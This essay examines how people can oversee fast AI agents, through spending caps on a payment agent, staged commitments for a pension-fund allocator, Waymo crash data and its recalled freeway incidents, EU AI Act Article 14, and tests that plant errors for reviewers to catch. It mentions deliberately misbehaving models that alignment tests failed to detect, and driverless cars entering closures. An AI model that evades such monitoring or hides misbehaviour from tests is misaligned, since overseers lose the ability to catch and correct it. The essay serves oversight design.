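Programmers who wrote code by hand could think about the design while they typed. An agent can build a feature in minutes, but a developer still needs as long as before to decide whether the feature is worth having. Someone now has to schedule that thinking early enough to affect what gets built. If the agent has misunderstood what users need, a careful review of the finished code may only confirm that it implements the wrong feature correctly.

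The proposal is an untested research agenda. It draws on 20 sources, eight academic and 12 informal, some of which came from web searches for phrases such as "slow programming movement". Most assume that people write the code themselves. The sources give reasons to slow down, but no evidence that pausing an agent helps developers catch more faults. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with later review, and to measure the attention, time and rework involved.

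Many organisations already stop their agents often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Steps are easy to count, but their consequences vary. Ten steps might be ten web searches, or nine searches and an email to every customer. Pausing before consequential choices avoids this problem, but someone has to recognise which choices those are. Choosing an outside software component, for example, can look routine until a month of work depends on it.

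Two questions settle much of the matter: whether people can undo the action cheaply, and whether it can wait for them.

| | People can undo it cheaply | People can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It can wait | Let it run and review a sample | Hold it until a person approves |
| It can't wait | Let it run and tell people afterwards | Rely on automatic limits that people set and tested beforehand |

The choice of agent also affects how much human review is needed, and accuracy scores alone may not show the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent, a difference of 96 reviews a day at 1,000 tasks a day.

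### A fast case: the payment agent

An agent might normally make 300 payments of €50 an hour, or €15,000 an hour. If a fault makes it send ten payments a second, and people need 20 minutes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent, 12,000 payments worth €600,000 will have left the account by then.

An automatic cap of €20,000 in any 60 minutes does not interrupt normal work, because it is a third more than the usual amount. After a quiet hour, the fault would reach the cap in 40 seconds. After a normal hour, only €5,000 would remain, and the fault would use it up in ten seconds. Either way, the company loses at most €20,000 if reaching the cap stops the agent until a person restarts it. Without that stop, the agent would resume paying as earlier payments dropped out of the 60-minute total.

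| Control | Most the company can lose in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | €600,000 |
| A cap of €20,000 on each of 30 faulty copies | €600,000 |
| One cap of €20,000 on the company's account | €20,000 |
| A 30-minute hold before the bank sends each payment | Nothing, if staff cancel the payments in time |

The cap therefore has to apply to the account rather than to each agent. It also has to be part of the software that releases the money, unlike Knight Capital's limit, which had no link to the router.

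A cap can't stop every fault. If the agent sent the usual payments to the wrong accounts at the usual rate, it would never reach the limit. At €15,000 an hour, the company would lose €600,000 in 40 working hours, the same amount as in the sudden burst. That fault is slow enough for people to catch, so a daily comparison of payments with invoices would be a better control than a tighter cap. A tighter cap could also block legitimate payments on a busy day at the end of the month. Staff can approve a higher limit for such days in advance, when they have time to check the reason.

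### A slow case: the pension fund

A pension fund might use an AI allocator that decides every five years how to divide the fund's investments. In thirty years it would make six decisions, far too few to judge it by results. One of them could be to move €200 million from bonds into toll roads, which the fund can't easily sell for 20 years.

The board could commit the money in stages of €40 million a year. Before the first payment, it would name early indicators, such as traffic and repair costs, and the values at which payments must stop. If the board chose them later, it might be tempted to pick whichever looked good. The indicators are surrogate outcomes, so the board should check that they predicted long-term returns on earlier toll roads.

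The table assumes that the roads earn either two percentage points a year more than bonds or two points less, without compounding, and that the indicators reveal poor roads before the third payment.

| | Gain over 20 years if the roads do well | Loss over 20 years if the roads do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Commit €200 million at once | €80 million | €80 million |
| Commit €40 million a year, and stop after two payments if the indicators are poor | €72 million | €31 million |

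Staging gives up €8 million if the advice is good and saves €49 million if it is bad, so it is worth doing if the chance of bad advice is more than about one in seven. The indicators also have to be reliable, because a false alarm that stopped good roads after two payments would cost the fund €41 million.

The allocator's authority should expire before its next decision unless the board renews it. As with other sunset clauses, renewal means little unless somebody is assigned to prepare the review. The board also needs a fallback, such as a simple mix of bonds and shares that the fund would hold if the board didn't renew the allocator. Without one, members might vote to keep a poor system because they feared leaving the money unmanaged.

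A later board should have the right to change the goal as well as the software. Today's board might want the highest return at a given level of risk, while members in 2041 might prefer steadier pensions or object to investing in car traffic. That right would be of little use if all the money were already committed to roads, but €120 million is still available after two stages.

A board that is short of money could abuse this right by accepting more risk so that the fund appeared to need smaller contributions. A year's notice to members, with protection for pensions they had already earned, would make this harder while still allowing honest changes.

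### When is it safer to leave people out?

At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres a second. If a remote supervisor took two seconds to approve braking, the car would travel about 36 metres before it began to brake, so a driverless car has to brake by itself.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on the same kinds of streets. That means about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 per cent fewer. The human figure includes an allowance for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 74 per cent.

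The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers screened the crash reports themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage, which other driverless car companies don't publish. The institute's president warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

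This is strong evidence that a system can be safer than people without a person approving each decision. But crashes are immediately visible and common enough to count, and human drivers provide a comparison. There is no such evidence for the pension fund or for most office agents.

A system with a very good average record can still have a specific weakness. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove into closed construction zones on freeways once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove into such zones in the San Francisco Bay area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars.

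In November, after the fix, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 and another appeared to try to get round a highway patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company could show it had corrected the problem. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, Fortune reported.

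The 82 per cent figure doesn't show whether the cars are safe on freeways, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Californian officials could not have intervened in any of these incidents as they happened, but they could limit where the cars drove, and they left the rest of the service running.

### How much harm does delay do?

Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. On that estimate, stopping the whole service for three months would lead to about 11 more such crashes if people drove the same miles themselves. The true number would probably be lower, because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. A halt would make sense only if it prevented more harm than these crashes would cause. A ban limited to freeways avoids most of these extra crashes.

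A human check can cause harmful delay. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The queueing model for human reviewers leaves out such surges, in which many identical cars send the same request within minutes.

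Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the streets might have required freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo paused its service during the outage and afterwards gave its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems reasonable, since the rule for a dark traffic light is simple and Waymo had introduced the confirmations from staff as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. To judge what was lost with the change, outsiders would need to know how often staff had told a car not to cross.

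Delay does far more harm in some cases than in others. A supplier who receives €50 half an hour late loses almost nothing, while a self-driving car that hesitates at a junction may block an ambulance. Any general rule about how much to slow AI down would be wrong for one of these two.

### Can fast agents meet Article 14 of the EU AI Act?

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page states that oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, the company that supplies the system, can build safeguards into it or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to:

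- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- stop it in a safe state.

When an AI system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision of other high-risk systems. The article covers only high-risk systems, which include an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that pays suppliers.

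A fast hiring agent could meet these requirements if the company delayed only the step that affects applicants. The agent might score 10,000 applications in an hour, but the company could wait a week before sending rejections, which would give staff time to check doubtful cases and reverse decisions where needed.

Complying is harder when an agent must act immediately, as when it balances an electricity grid. People can set its limits in advance, and Article 14 allows built-in safeguards, but nobody could override a particular decision within milliseconds. The lack of an override may be permitted under the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate". No court has yet decided how much that phrase permits, because the duties don't begin until December 2027.

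*Regulating AI Agents* is more sceptical, arguing that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. An automatic emergency stop needs a trigger that someone anticipated, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. This objection is convincing for a general-purpose agent that moves between email, payments and databases. It is weaker for a hiring agent, because the company knows in advance what the agent can do and can keep each application open until someone has checked it.

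The paper also finds a gap between the Act's rules for design and its rules for use. Providers must design for oversight and give instructions. Deployers must assign competent people and monitor the system, but the Act does not clearly require them to put complex oversight measures into practice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes a similar imbalance in who is responsible for reducing automation bias. A provider might warn users about the bias on the screen, but this doesn't give a reviewer more time or a better chance of spotting a mistake.

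Some organisations could divide oversight among people who act at different speeds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that transcribes applicants' speech less accurately for some groups than for others. One person can ignore the system's score and assess an applicant independently. Others look for patterns across many applicants and can stop the scoring, while compliance staff can also propose a lasting repair. The person assessing individual applicants would struggle to see the pattern from a few cases, and the others would find it too late to help the earliest applicants.

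### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airport security software tests staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. To test people who review an AI agent's actions, a tester might similarly add a payment to an unknown account or a command that deletes a live database to the actions awaiting approval. The software must block these planted actions even if a reviewer approves them. The tester then records how many the reviewers caught and how long they took.

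Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. They also propose reporting how long after an agent's action the first warning, the review and the repair each happen. Companies could then use measurements instead of assumptions such as the payment company's 20 minutes.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. Ten reviewers who each handle 130 requests a day, with one planted error in every 50, would need about eight working days to see 200 planted errors.

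Planted errors also change what they measure. Organisations use only systems that are already good at their task, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out, so real mistakes are rare and hard to spot. With one planted error for every 50 real requests, a reviewer who normally sees one error in 1,000 requests would see about 21, and would probably pay more attention. That is useful while the tests continue, but if a team stops testing, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than the tests measured. The planted requests also take time. In the earlier example of two reviewers with 38 requests an hour, they would raise the average wait from 28 minutes to about 46.

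Testers can plant only the errors they can imagine or copy from past incidents. They can also plant a model deliberately trained to misbehave, but Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish such models from models in normal use. This weakness is serious because companies already delegate work to agents whose alignment they cannot guarantee.

Organisations can plant errors to improve reviews as well as to grade them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A company could ask half its reviewers to write down a judgement before they see the agent's explanation, then compare how many planted errors each half caught.

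The pension fund could use the same method without waiting 20 years. Its staff could leave the management fees out of one copy of the allocator's report, see whether the board's advisers noticed, and correct the report before the vote. This would show whether the advisers read carefully, though not whether toll roads were a good investment.

Drill results should determine how fast the system may run. If a drill on a Sunday night showed that staff needed 40 minutes to stop the payment agent, the 30-minute hold would be too short. The company would have to use a longer hold until staff could stop the agent faster.
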